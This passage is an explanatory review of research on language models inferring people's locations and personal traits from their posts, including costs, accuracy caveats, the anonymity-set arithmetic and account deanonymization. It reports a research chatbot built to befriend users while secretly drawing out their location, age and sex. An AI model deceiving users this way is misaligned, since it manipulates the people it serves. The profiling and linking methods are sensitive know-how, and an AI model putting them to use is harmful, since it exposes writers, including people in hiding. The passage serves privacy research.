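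GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of all labels, and at least one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. For location, its first guess was right for 200 of the 232 writers (86.2%). It scored higher on place of birth (92.7%), but only 41 people had that label, and most of those labels were easy. Its lowest score was 62.5%, for income. Across all traits, accuracy rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to 66% for the largest, with 70 billion.

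Staab and colleagues tested only users whose comments had given a human reader enough clues to infer a location. Harrigian tested users regardless of what their comments contained, so that system's much lower result, 45% of American Reddit users placed within 100 miles, is not directly comparable with these percentages.

GPT-4 is unlikely to have relied on remembering the comments word for word, although they had been online for years and may well have been in its training data. The researchers gave the models the beginnings of 720 of the longer comments and had them continue each one. Almost all the close matches were text that appears all over the web, such as well-known jokes and the addresses of popular sites. The researchers could not run this check on the Claude models. GPT-4 also worked out many of the 51 details for which the human labellers had needed the subreddit's name.

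### Hard for a person, easy for a model

The difficulty ratings show which kinds of clue a model handles well. At level 1, the writer more or less states the answer. The Vancouver comment about fare zones is level 2 because it mentions Canada's "western capital" and Stanley Park. The Singapore comment, at level 3, takes some reasoning, but the labellers had to work out the location without a search engine.

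From level 4, they could search the web. The example at that level is the Vancouver comment without the words about Canada. A reader who has never heard of Stanley Park has to look it up, but then needs little further reasoning. At level 5, a reader may need both a search and some reasoning. In the example, the writer recalls being baptised but never names a country or a church. The reader has to recognise that repeated dousing in holy water is probably an Orthodox baptism, and then connect ruins that are half in the British Museum with the Parthenon in Athens.

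The table shows GPT-4's accuracy at each level for five traits: location, place of birth, age, occupation and income.

| Level | Labels tested | Of which locations | GPT-4's first guess right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 187 | 71 | 85.0% |
| 2 | 174 | 68 | 78.2% |
| 3 | 95 | 54 | 77.9% |
| 4 | 38 | 31 | 84.2% |
| 5 | 13 | 8 | 69.2% |

Accuracy fell as the examples got harder for people, except at level 4, where GPT-4 did almost as well as at level 1. Staab and colleagues explain that many level 4 examples depend on a fact that a person has to look up, such as the name of a local drink. Someone who has never heard of the Belgian beer Jupiler can't infer a location from a mention of it. A model's training text probably includes the name many times in connection with Belgium, so the clue is one of the easier ones for the model.

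Level 4 has only 38 labels, and three more mistakes would have put it below level 3, so the exact figures don't mean much. The explanation is still plausible, and it matters for writers because a drink unknown abroad can be a stronger cue to where they live than a famous one, even though it feels safe to mention.

The ratings also depend on who gave them. The labellers worked in Zurich, and a reader from Singapore would have recognised the Singapore comment at once. A human expert usually knows a few places that well, while GPT-4 could draw on at least some local knowledge of a great many places.

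### Four cents a profile

Staab and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 did the work at about a hundredth of the human cost and in a 240th of the time. Two researchers spent about eight hours a day for a week on the labels, a total of 112 hours, which would cost $2,240 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20.

The time comparison somewhat overstates GPT-4's speed advantage. GPT-4 processed eight profiles at once, and one at a time it would have been only about 30 times as fast as the researchers. The researchers' hours also included rating the certainty and difficulty of each label. But a program, unlike a person, can run requests in parallel, and the main limit on GPT-4's speed was OpenAI's cap on requests per minute.

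The price probably matters more than the speed. A profile cost about four cents with GPT-4 and a little over $4 with a human. For the forum with 100,000 writers from the first section, that is roughly $4,000 with GPT-4 and $430,000 with humans. At the human price, it makes sense to investigate only people who are already of interest, whereas with GPT-4 somebody could profile the whole forum first and then decide whom to look at.

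### A chatbot that asks the questions

Besides analyzing existing text, a chatbot can prompt people to reveal more clues about where they live. Like Katz's dialect quiz, it can ask the questions that would best distinguish between the remaining possible places.

Staab and colleagues built a chatbot to be good company while secretly trying to find out the user's location, age and sex. After each message from the user, it wrote private notes on what it had learned and what to find out next, then sent a friendly reply. It might make up a story about its own life and ask what the traffic was like where the user lived.

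Testing the chatbot on real people would have been unethical, so GPT-4 also simulated the users, who were 20 invented people. It was instructed not to reveal their location, age or sex. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 60.3% of the time for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex.

It is hard to tell how well this would carry over to real conversations. The simulated users were instructed to be specific and to let their background show, so they probably revealed more than a wary person would. But they avoided naming their city, and many real people would name theirs if a friendly chatbot asked. The experiment does show that a chatbot using a model from 2023 could often learn a user's location without asking for it directly.

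### An invented Reddit

Staab and colleagues kept their Reddit data private to protect the people in it, so other researchers could not test on it. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) built a substitute, SynthPAI, which they described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. They used GPT-4 to invent 300 people, each with a home, a birthplace, a job and a writing style. Language models then played these people in 103 simulated Reddit threads, with instructions to hint at their backgrounds without stating them.

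This produced 7,823 comments. The researchers reviewed all of them by hand, labelled which traits a reader could infer, and kept only the labels that matched the invented profiles. When 40 people tried to tell these comments from real Reddit comments, they were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

Yukhymenko and colleagues tested 18 models on the dataset. GPT-4 was again the best, closely followed by Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 scored 76% across all traits. On location it scored 80.0%, about six points lower than on the real profiles. One likely reason is that real people sometimes say where they live, while the invented people avoided doing so.

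The people in the dataset are invented and have known addresses, so nobody has to guess where they live from the same comments that the model sees. But a model also wrote the clues to each city, so they may be more stereotyped than what real residents write, and other models may find them unusually easy to recognise. The dataset also leaves out cases where the comments gave nothing away, since the labels cover only traits that a reader could infer.

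*Beyond PII* (September 2025), a study of how people try to rewrite text that reveals personal traits, called SynthPAI the only public dataset for inferring such traits from text. Few researchers have studied trait inference. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that fewer than 8% dealt with it or either of two related risks.

### Agents that build a profile

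Many active accounts have far more text than the profiles in these tests, and most of it has nothing to do with where the writer lives. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that divides the work among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. One fetches the posts in batches of ten. Another looks for personal details and records each one with its evidence and a confidence score. A third merges new findings into the profile and resolves contradictions, and a coordinator decides what to do next. The system continues until no posts are left.

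Du and colleagues compared it on SynthPAI with the method from the original Reddit study, in which the model gets all the comments in a single request. These are the results for location alone:

| Model | Single request | AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.0% | 88.1% |
| Claude 3 | 71.2% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 66.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen 2 | 76.9% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3 | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 89.7% |

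A conventional tool that searches text for personal details scored 29.5%, so most of these locations took some inference. Dividing the work among agents improved every model's score, by 21 points for Claude 3 but less than one for Llama 3. With agents, Claude 3 did better than GPT-5.

GPT-5, the newest model in the table, came out in August 2025, and the leading labs have released stronger models since. Its score may be slightly too high, because SynthPAI had been public for more than a year by then and could have been in its training data. The best scores are already around 90%, so the dataset leaves little room for better models to score higher.

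Du and colleagues replaced 10% of each invented person's comments with comments by other people to test whether irrelevant material would make the system less accurate. Accuracy fell only slightly. An occasional remark that points to the wrong city therefore probably won't lead to a wrong guess, although the test used random comments, not ones written to suggest a false location.

They also ran AutoProfiler on 250 real Reddit users with an average of 857 posts and comments each. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 inferred details and judged nearly all of them correct. But they had no independent information about these users, so they could only judge whether each detail followed from the text.

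On Twitter data, the full system with GPT-4 took about 30 seconds and cost 59 cents per user. The agent that looks for personal details took 7 seconds and cost 23 cents when run alone. The researchers estimated that a person would need about an hour to do the same job.

Later results cast some doubt on whether the extra agents are worth the money. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on SynthPAI with the newer model GPT-4o. Across all eight traits, the single request scored 88.7% and AutoProfiler 88.3%. They counted a correct country as a success even when the label was a city, and this more lenient scoring may have hidden a difference in precision. Newer models may also need less help. AutoProfiler finished profiling only 144 of 208 real Reddit users, some of whom had very long histories.

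### Small models on a private machine

GPT-4 and GPT-5 run on OpenAI's computers, so the company can refuse a request or close an account. No company can do this when a model runs on the user's own machine. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks, lists easier and cheaper access to powerful models, including open ones, among the trends that help attackers.

In May 2026, Makhlouf and colleagues tested whether ten open models were good enough to infer a location. The models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters and included versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. The researchers ran them on a machine with two data-centre graphics cards, using a set of 525 short synthetic texts that Staab and colleagues had released in 2023. Each text was an invented person's answer to a question.

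Accuracy across all traits ranged from 37% to 73%, depending on the model. The average was 86.8% for sex and 38.9% for age, which was the hardest trait, so the average for location was at least 38.9%.

Model size was a poor guide to performance. Gemma 4, with 12 billion parameters, beat Qwen 3, with 14 billion, and the 13-billion version of Llama 2 did worse than several smaller models. Models trained on more text tended to score higher, which makes sense if the task depends on training text about many places. But the models differed in too many other ways for Makhlouf and colleagues to be sure that the amount of text was the cause.

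In 2023, GPT-4 scored 73.7% on the same 525 texts, so the best small model of 2026 roughly equalled the strongest model in the original study. The comparison is approximate because GPT-4 was given the question that each text was answering, and the 2026 study gave half marks for answers that were right but less precise. The 2026 study also used Gemma 4 to grade the free-text answers, including Gemma 4's own.

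### Whether the stated reasons produced the guess

Unlike a table of word frequencies, a language model can give reasons for its guess in ordinary sentences. If it cites the hook turn as its reason for guessing Melbourne, anyone can look up where drivers make hook turns. That shows whether the reason is a good one, but not whether it produced the guess. The model might have guessed Melbourne mainly because it is a big city in a country whose spelling fits the text, and still mentioned only the hook turn in its explanation.

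Some influences on a model's answer are unlikely to appear in its explanation. The models that Lavrouk and colleagues tested named Russia too often when the question was in Russian, but if asked to explain their answers, they would probably have given reasons to do with the dish.

A better way to test which words a model relies on is to change the text and ask again. Researchers did this with Jodel posts by deleting one word at a time. If the answer is still Melbourne after someone changes "hook turn" to "right turn", the original phrase wasn't necessary for that answer.

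Khan and colleagues ran a test of this kind on whole posts. Their system, GraphProfiler, turns a person's posts into a graph of facts and the relationships between them, with each item linked to the post it came from. To infer a trait, GPT-4o retrieves the relevant part of the graph and cites the items that support its answer, so the system can list the posts behind them. Across all eight traits in SynthPAI, GraphProfiler scored 86.7%, slightly below the two simpler methods.

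The researchers then took 30 invented people whose traits the system had inferred correctly. They deleted the posts it had cited, rebuilt the graph from the rest and had the system infer the traits again. The success rate fell from 100% to 66.4%. When they deleted the same number of posts at random instead, it fell to 80.9%. Location was one of the four traits for which deleting the cited posts reduced the success rate most.

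The citations were therefore better than arbitrary, but two-thirds of the guesses stayed the same when every post cited for them was removed. The remaining posts may have contained other clues to the same answer, which is likely for anyone who often writes about their own city, or the cited posts may have had little to do with some of the guesses. In a separate test, the cited posts alone were enough for a correct guess 58.2% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the same number of random posts. This makes it more likely that the citations were usually relevant and that the remaining posts contained further clues.

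Even so, the test can show that a post influenced the guess but not which detail in the post was responsible. A post about waiting for a tram in the rain might influence the guess through the tram, the weather or the spelling of one word, and deleting the post removes all three. A writer who asks a model what gave away their location will get a useful list of things to change, but the model may still guess the same place after they change everything on it.

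## What the accuracy figures do and do not show

In the ETH Zurich study, GPT-4's first guess was right for 86.2% of the Reddit users who had a location label. Staab and colleagues could score the model only on users whose location a human reader had already inferred, so this figure is not the chance that a model can locate a random person from their comments.

### From 86% to 38%

The labellers recorded a location for 251 of the 520 writers, and were certain enough about 232 for those labels to count. GPT-4 got 200 of those 232 right. If nobody could have located any of the other 288 writers, GPT-4 located 200 of the 520, or 38%.

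The model located about 39% of all the writers, which is the share who left usable clues (45%) multiplied by its accuracy on those writers (86%). The share who leave clues depends mainly on who is writing and about what, while the accuracy depends mainly on the model. On a forum where only 10% of people left such clues, an equally accurate model would locate fewer than 9% of the forum's writers.

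The certainty filter also made the test slightly easier, because it removed 4 of the 12 location labels at the hardest level but only 2 of the 73 at the easiest.

Even 38% is not an estimate for Reddit as a whole, because the researchers chose forums where posts were likely to reveal personal information. They had GPT-4 suggest subreddits whose members tend to share a trait, then filtered the list by hand. More than 100 of the 381 subreddits are named after places, and people who post in a forum about Houston tend to write about Houston. The labellers were also instructed to curate profiles that contained personal information, so profiles without any may be under-represented.

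On the other hand, 38% could be too low. GPT-4 worked out many details that the labellers could identify only with the subreddit's name, so it may also have been right about some writers they couldn't place at all. It also saw only comments from the chosen forums, and at most about four and a half pages per person. Someone trying to find a particular user would collect everything that user had written.

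The labels seem fairly reliable. A second labeller checked about a quarter of the dataset, and the two labellers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels they were both quite certain about, across all eight traits. Only seven of the other 24 were strong disagreements. Most of the rest were cases like "Boston" and "Massachusetts", where one answer was less precise. GPT-4's accuracy was 92.7% on the 222 agreed labels, compared with 85.5% on the full set. Some of its apparent mistakes therefore probably came from doubtful labels, although labels that two people agree on are also likely to be easier.

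### What counts as the right answer

Two labellers can agree on where a writer lives and both be wrong. If a Reddit user in Leeds convincingly pretends to live in Glasgow, the labellers and GPT-4 can all answer "Glasgow", and the model's guess will be scored as correct. The same can happen when a fan writes about a distant city as if it were home. This kind of test can't detect errors that a careful reader would share with the model.

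Taking locations from what users say about themselves avoids some of this. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* collected such statements much as Harrigian had, then checked a random 100 users by hand. The program extracted the right American state in 46 of the 51 cases that could be verified. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 80% to 96%. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a system that located everybody perfectly would score only about 90%.

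Users' locations can also be taken from their profiles. *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (Pavalanathan and Eisenstein, 2015) compared profile locations with geotags for users in the ten largest American metropolitan areas and found that the two nearly always agreed. But the program used for the comparison recognised only standard forms such as "Chicago, IL", so it missed people who had written "ATL" for Atlanta or "Pixburgh" for Pittsburgh. Those people may also use the most local language elsewhere.

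Geotagged data includes people who are away from home. Brooklyn has more residents than Manhattan, yet Pavalanathan and Eisenstein's data under-represented Brooklyn and over-represented Manhattan, possibly because people were tweeting from work. Johnson, Sengupta and colleagues (2016), in *The Geography and Importance of Localness in Geotagged Social Media*, tested the common assumption that geotagged posts come from people who live nearby and found that it held only about 75% of the time. A system trained on geotags will therefore learn some of its local vocabulary from visitors. If the test also uses geotags, it will treat a tourist's hotel, rather than their home, as the correct answer.

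### People who have moved

Moving causes errors in both directions. In *Explainability of machine learning approaches in forensic linguistics*, a study of Jodel posts, the researchers treat the location of each post as the correct dialect region, but acknowledge that people bring their way of speaking with them when they move. If a student from Hamburg writes a typically northern post in Munich and the classifier answers "north", the answer is counted as wrong even though it matches the student's origin. Figures like these may therefore understate how well software recognises where people grew up.

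For current residence, the problem is more often an out-of-date label. ISAAC covers 17 years of Reddit. To locate a user, its software uses posts from up to 30 months before and after a given month, then stores the result and normally reuses it whenever that user appears again. Someone who moved from Ohio to Texas in 2015 can still be labeled as living in Ohio until 2023. About one American in 40 moves to another state each year, so over several years this affects many people.

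Like Harrigian, the researchers discarded self-descriptions that mentioned moving. That makes the labels cleaner, but it probably also leaves the test with fewer recent movers, who are among the hardest people to locate.

### Which writers and places the tests cover

Very few people geotag their posts, so it matters whether those who do are typical. In Pavalanathan and Eisenstein's data, people who used geotags were about two years younger on average than those who gave a location in their profile, and slightly more likely to be women. The researchers estimated age and sex from first names, so the sizes of these differences are approximate. People who used geotags also used about 50% more of the local slang the researchers had identified.

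The amount a person wrote had the largest effect on accuracy, and people who geotagged wrote more. When Pavalanathan and Eisenstein compared users with similar numbers of messages, those who geotagged and those who didn't were about equally easy to locate. But a sample of geotagging users contains fewer people who rarely post, so overall accuracy is higher for that sample. The researchers concluded that tests on geotagged data probably overestimate how well text geolocation works for everyone else.

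Accuracy was also higher for men than for women, and highest for men over 40. Older men named more local entities, especially sports teams, while younger people used more slang, and team names were evidently the better clue. A single average therefore does not show how exposure differs between groups, and those differences may not be the same for a language model, which can use many other kinds of evidence.

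Accuracy also depends on where people live. *The Effect of Population and "Structural" Biases on Social Media-based Algorithms* (Johnson, McMahon and colleagues, 2017) found that geolocation systems did significantly worse for rural users. The text-based system placed urban users within 100 km of their true location about 2.3 times as often as rural users. For a system based on social networks, the ratio was 1.3. Part of the reason is that when there is little evidence, the best guess is a large city, because more people live there. But in some cases the systems did badly for rural users even when trained only on rural users, so a lack of rural data can't be the whole explanation.

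Removing the base rate creates a different problem. ISAAC weighted the states equally in training so that California, New York and Texas would not dominate the predictions. In the finished corpus, Wyoming has 4.6 times as many users as its share of the population would suggest, and New Jersey has about half as many. Some of this may be because the system identifies a state more readily when its residents write about distinctive things. But if the system placed even a small share of Californians in Wyoming, they would outnumber the real users from Wyoming.

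In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter*, Huang and Carley (2019) found that more than 40% of users writing in Indonesian geotagged their posts, compared with less than 3% of those writing in Korean. A worldwide sample of geotagged tweets is therefore likely to contain too many Indonesian speakers. Han and colleagues found these users relatively easy to locate, so accuracy measured on such a sample will be too high for the world as a whole.

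The only African places on the list of subreddits that Staab and colleagues used to test language models are South Africa, Johannesburg and Cape Town. Their 86.2% accuracy figure is therefore almost no evidence of how well GPT-4 could locate a writer in Lagos or Nairobi.

### Planted clues and generous scoring

Synthetic texts avoid doubtful labels, but their makers decide how much evidence each one contains. Staab and colleagues generated more than 1,000 synthetic examples and kept 525 after removing those that did not contain the intended trait. GPT-4's accuracy across all traits still fell from 94.7% on the easiest examples to 64.7% on the hardest, so it can guess wrong even when a text contains a clue. These examples can't show how often ordinary writing contains one.

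Scoring rules can raise the figures too. The labellers in the Reddit study recorded the most precise location they could infer, which for some writers might be only a country. If the label was "United Kingdom" and GPT-4 answered "London, UK", the answer counted as correct, even though the writer could have lived in Leeds. The 86.2% therefore combines matches to cities with matches to larger areas, and some of the cities GPT-4 named may be wrong.

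Khan and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it named a larger area containing the right place. That rule is reasonable for comparing methods, but "Ohio" is much less useful than "Cleveland" to someone looking for a person in that city.

Even an error given in kilometres can mislead. ISAAC's reported median error for American users is 0 km because its researchers measured from the centre of the predicted state to the centre of the true one. If the system places a user in El Paso in Texas, the error is zero, although El Paso is several hundred kilometres from the centre of the state.

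### When nobody names a place

All the users in ISAAC's test had stated their location somewhere in their posts. Most Reddit users never do. The researchers therefore repeated the test after deleting the names of cities, states and countries. These are the results for 6,413 Americans:

| Measure | Place names kept | Place names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right state | 75.4% | 47.6% |
| Right state among the first five guesses | 91.1% | 75.4% |
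| Predicted state's centre within 500 km of the true one's | 80.3% | 60.7% |

Telling Americans from everyone else was hardly more difficult without place names. So for people who never name a place, the country is still easy to infer, but a guess at the state is wrong slightly more often than it is right.

The figures in the second column may be too low for people who never state where they live, because such people may still mention the traffic in Austin, and the deletion removed "Austin" as well. The figures may also be too high for text alone, since the system could still use which subreddits people posted in and when. The system is a fairly simple statistical model, and a current language model would probably infer more from the remaining words. Still, the comparison shows how much a headline figure can depend on including people who had said where they lived.

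### Calibration

A system that is right half the time is much more useful if its stated confidence shows which guesses are likely to be right. This depends on calibration. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) defines a well-calibrated model as one for which a fraction p of the predictions made with confidence p are correct. If a model attaches 90% confidence to 100 guesses about where people live, about 90 should be right. If only 70 are, the model is overconfident.

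Language models tend to be overconfident. A preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), tested commercially available models on a range of tasks and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The literature reviewed in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) likewise suggests that a model's raw confidence often needs correcting before use. Neither result is specific to guessing locations, but there is no obvious reason that task would be an exception.

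The kind of confidence a study measures also matters. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model assigns to its words, the confidence it states when asked ("I am 80% sure"), and signals in its behaviour. It warns that these are not interchangeable. Someone who asks a chatbot where a writer lives normally sees only the text of the answer.

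ISAAC provides direct evidence about confidence in location predictions, though from its statistical model. When the model predicted whether a user was American, its confidence scores were too low but still informative, because accuracy rose from 78% for the least confident predictions to 97% for the most confident. A simple conversion table could therefore correct the scores, and it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9 percentage points to about 1.

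The state-level confidence scores were nearly useless for telling correct labels from wrong ones. Between 73% and 83% of the labels were correct whatever the score. Replacing every score with the average accuracy, about 77%, would have made the scores well calibrated, but they still would not have shown which users the system had placed correctly.

That 77% also applies only to users who had named places. With the names removed, about 52% of the state labels were right. A confidence score that is accurate for users who name places is therefore far too high for those who don't, and the person reading the score may not know which kind of user it describes.

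Well-calibrated confidence scores would represent uncertainty more accurately, but they would also make profiling more dangerous by showing which guesses to trust. *I Can Tell Your Secrets* (2025) inferred personal traits from people's histories of using small apps inside a larger one. The raw confidence scores did not reflect accuracy, so the researchers recalibrated them to pick out the users whose traits they could infer reliably. Somebody with thousands of guessed locations could do the same, so an overall accuracy of 38% offers little protection to a person whose guess is among the reliable ones.

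### Systems that must always name a place

The prompt in the Reddit study did not offer "unknown" as an answer. This did not lower the accuracy score, because the score excluded the 288 writers without a usable location label. Outside a test, such writers would be included.

Suppose someone runs GPT-4 on 1,000 similar profiles. About 446 contain usable clues, and it places 384 of those writers correctly and 62 incorrectly. If it must also guess for the other 554, and all of those guesses are wrong, 38% of the 1,000 locations it lists are right. If it could identify those 554 profiles and skip them, the list would have 446 locations, and 86% would be right. Both lists expose the same 384 people, but the first gives false locations for 616 others, compared with 62 in the second.

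How often a model declines to answer can depend heavily on the answer format. When shown photographs in *GeoContext* (2026), models declined to name a building in 43.6% of responses if the format allowed "unknown" as an answer, and in 1.6% if it did not. A specific answer may therefore reflect only the lack of an "unknown" option.

When a system can decline to answer, its accuracy should be reported along with the share of people for whom it gave an answer. ISAAC's software names a state only when one clearly stands out, and it returns "unknown" for anyone with fewer than ten usable posts. It assigned a state to about 1.7 million of 30 million users, or just under 6%. If between 52% and 77% of those labels are right, it found the correct state for only 3% to 4% of all users. The remaining users should not all be counted as failures, because many were not American and the system gave many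 of them a broader location.

### A test that would settle the question

None of the studies above shows how often a current model could find the home of an ordinary person who hadn't said where they lived. Measuring that would require consenting writers, verified addresses, posts that weren't hand-picked, and a model that is allowed to abstain.

Researchers could recruit people who use a platform, including those who rarely post, and confirm each address by mailing a code to it. Participants would also list where they grew up and where they had lived since, with dates. The researchers could then score each guess against the writer's home at the time and check whether a wrong guess matched a former home. Participants would hand over their full posting history up to a date before recruitment, so that they couldn't tidy it up first. Using posts written after the model's training ended would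 rule out memorised answers.

The model would receive the text without profile fields. It could answer with a country, region, city or neighbourhood, or "unknown", and would give its confidence. For each level, the researchers would report how many people the model placed correctly, placed wrongly and did not place. They would separate writers who had named their home from those who had not, and compare the results with those from always guessing the largest city. Some participants could also write a few extra posts meant to suggest a false location, since existing tests provide little evidence about deliberate deception.

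With 2,000 participants, the margin of error on an overall figure would be about two percentage points. For a group of 200, such as rural writers, it would be about seven, so researchers would have to recruit extra people from any group they wanted to examine closely.

Even this test would probably overstate how easily a model could locate people who fear being found. They are the least likely to give researchers their address, and they probably write more carefully than people who volunteer.

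## From a place to a person: how a guessed location harms privacy

A guessed city rarely identifies anybody. If a writer is hiding from a violent former partner and the guess is "Cleveland", hundreds of thousands of people still fit. The guess becomes dangerous when someone combines it with other facts, because each fact rules out most of the people who remain. The people who fit everything a guesser knows about the writer are called the anonymity set, and location often shrinks it more than any other trait.

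### From 340 million people to 13

Suppose a writer lives in a country of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, and a guesser correctly infers a city of 200,000. Three more facts then narrow the group:

| Fact | Share of people who fit | People left | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1 in 1,700 | 200,000 | 10.7 |
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 100,000 | 1.0 |
| Five-year age band | about 1 in 15 | 6,667 | 3.9 |
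| Occupation | 1 in 500 | 13 | 9.0 |

Each bit of information halves the number of people the writer could be. A fact that fits 1 person in 1,700 therefore supplies log₂(1,700), or about 10.7 bits. Picking one person out of 340 million takes about 28.3 bits, and these four facts supply 24.6. Without the city, the other three would fit about 22,700 people across the country.

A writer is easier to identify in a smaller place. In a town of 15,000, the same sex, age band and occupation would fit one person on average. Text geolocation works less well for rural writers, but a correct guess exposes them more.

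The calculation assumes that the facts are independent, but real occupations are not equally common in both sexes, at every age and in every city. About 27 people in the city fit both the age band and the occupation. If nine in ten people in that occupation are women, 24 of the 27 are women and fewer than three are men, so a man is much easier to single out than if there were 13. A person is harder to single out if the occupation is concentrated in the city. If it is five times as common there as nationally, about 67 people fit instead of 13.

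The calculation also assumes that all four facts are right. GPT-4's location guesses were right 86% of the time for writers who had left usable clues. If each of the four facts were as likely to be right, and the errors were independent, all four would be right only about 55% of the time, and in the other cases the writer wouldn't be among the 13.

In 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth single out about 87% of Americans. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) still cites the figure as a classic result. A rough calculation gives a similar number. Two sexes and 80 years of birth dates make about 58,000 combinations, while a ZIP code might hold 10,000 people. If every combination were equally likely, about 84% of those people would have one that was unique in their ZIP code. Philippe Golle repeated Sweeney's calculation in 2006 and got about 63%.

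Few people post their ZIP code or date of birth. But "40 today!" in a dated post reveals the writer's date of birth, and a complaint about a school crossing may place them in an area about the size of a ZIP code.

To put a name to even a unique combination of facts, somebody needs a list that connects those facts to people, such as an electoral roll, a professional register or LinkedIn. Sweeney's facts were in a table, so a computer could compare them directly with another table. The facts in forum posts are scattered through ordinary sentences, and until recently a person had to read the posts to find them.

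### Linking accounts with language models

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether language models could do that reading for thousands of accounts. They needed pseudonymous accounts (accounts with a stable name that isn't the owner's real one) whose owners they already knew. For one test, they took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then had the system try to match each LinkedIn profile to its owner's forum account.

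Two other tests checked whether the system could match two halves of a Reddit user's history. One left a gap of a year between the halves, and the other separated posts in a large film forum from posts in smaller ones.

A model first summarises each person's posts, and a search finds the most similar profiles. Models then compare the most likely candidates and estimate how good the best match is. The system answers only when that estimate is high enough, which let the researchers trade recall (fewer people matched) for precision (fewer wrong answers). They compared the system with an older method adapted from a 2008 attack that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

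| Test | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit, a year apart | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |
| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |

The paper's summary gives a best result of 68% recall at 90% precision. That matches the Hacker News test with only 1,000 candidates, but recall was about 55% with all 89,000. The result at 99% precision is less certain than the table suggests, because the paper's analysis of pool size gives 33.0% for the same number of candidates.

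In the film test, the system matched people more often when they had written more about the same things. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

Lermen and colleagues also gave summaries of 338 Hacker News users to an agent that could search the web, and asked it for their names. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On a Reddit forum about software careers, the agent identified only 9 of 36 people, probably because many of them wrote about the job in general rather than their own employer or projects.

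The researchers did not repeat the tests without location information, so we can't tell how much of this success depended on it, but it was clearly available to the models. For the test with a year's gap, the instructions listed city or region first among the traits to record and excluded countries as too common to help. The researchers left the names of local businesses in the Hacker News profiles because searching for a café would reveal its city but not identify the customer. The film test used only film reviews and matched far fewer people, but it also gave the models much less information of every other kind.

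*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which location helped identify a person. The researchers masked names, email addresses and similar details in 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own group, then gave the conversations to an agent with web access. The agent correctly named one person, while most of the other conversations led only to a broad group. To identify that person, it used a rough location and an affiliation to define the first set of candidates, then narrowed the set by role and research topic. Clues about publications left a few people, and the dates of events in the chats identified the right one. Location therefore helped early in the search, when there were still many people to rule out.

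### Objections to the matching results

flyingpenguin's *AI Security Researchers Getting Better at Crying Wolf About Privacy*, a post on a security blog, objects that the Hacker News users had linked their own accounts, so they were hardly people in hiding. Lermen and colleagues say much the same, and accept that their recall may be too high for the average account. The halves of one Reddit history are also likely to resemble each other more than a person's official account resembles a secret one.

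The blog argues that a few false details would defeat the method, but the paper did not test this. The blog also suggests that the models may have memorised some of the profiles. Lermen and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt that LinkedIn profiles are in most training data. They also found that giving a model more time to reason improved the results, which memorisation alone wouldn't explain.

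Another complaint on the blog, that models have only made an old attack easier, is largely true. Lermen and colleagues agree that a skilled investigator would notice the same signals. But as with guessing a location, the effort required was most of the protection that ordinary people had. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a summary for general readers, Lermen suggests asking whether a team of smart investigators could work out who you are from your posts, because if they could, a model probably can too.

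A more serious problem is that in the main tests, the candidates always included the right answer. In practice, many forum users have no LinkedIn profile. Suppose a system correctly matches 50% of the people who have one, gives a wrong match for 5% of them, and also gives a match for 1% of the people who have none. Then 91% of its matches are right if everyone has a profile, but only about 32% are right if one person in 100 has one.

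Lermen and colleagues estimated that a version of their system could still identify 9% of the users who had a match, at 90% precision, even if only one user in 10,000 had one. They based this estimate on a test with 5,000 users who had no match, and it can hold only if the system, at its strictest setting, wrongly matched none of them. But a system that wrongly matched one such user in 10,000 would probably also have made no errors in a test of that size, and its precision would be only about 8%. The researchers acknowledge that the measure varies a lot when matches are so rare.

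Newer models still find some people more easily than others, such as those with a website that describes their work, which most people don't have. Wen and Li had a model write 822 invented interviews using public facts about real people, all of whom had identified themselves on Reddit. In October 2026 they reported that the five best of 15 set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three models managed 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. But when Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews, from which the publisher had removed identifying details, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%.

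### Who might make the guess

The same guess is worth different amounts to different people, depending on what they already know.

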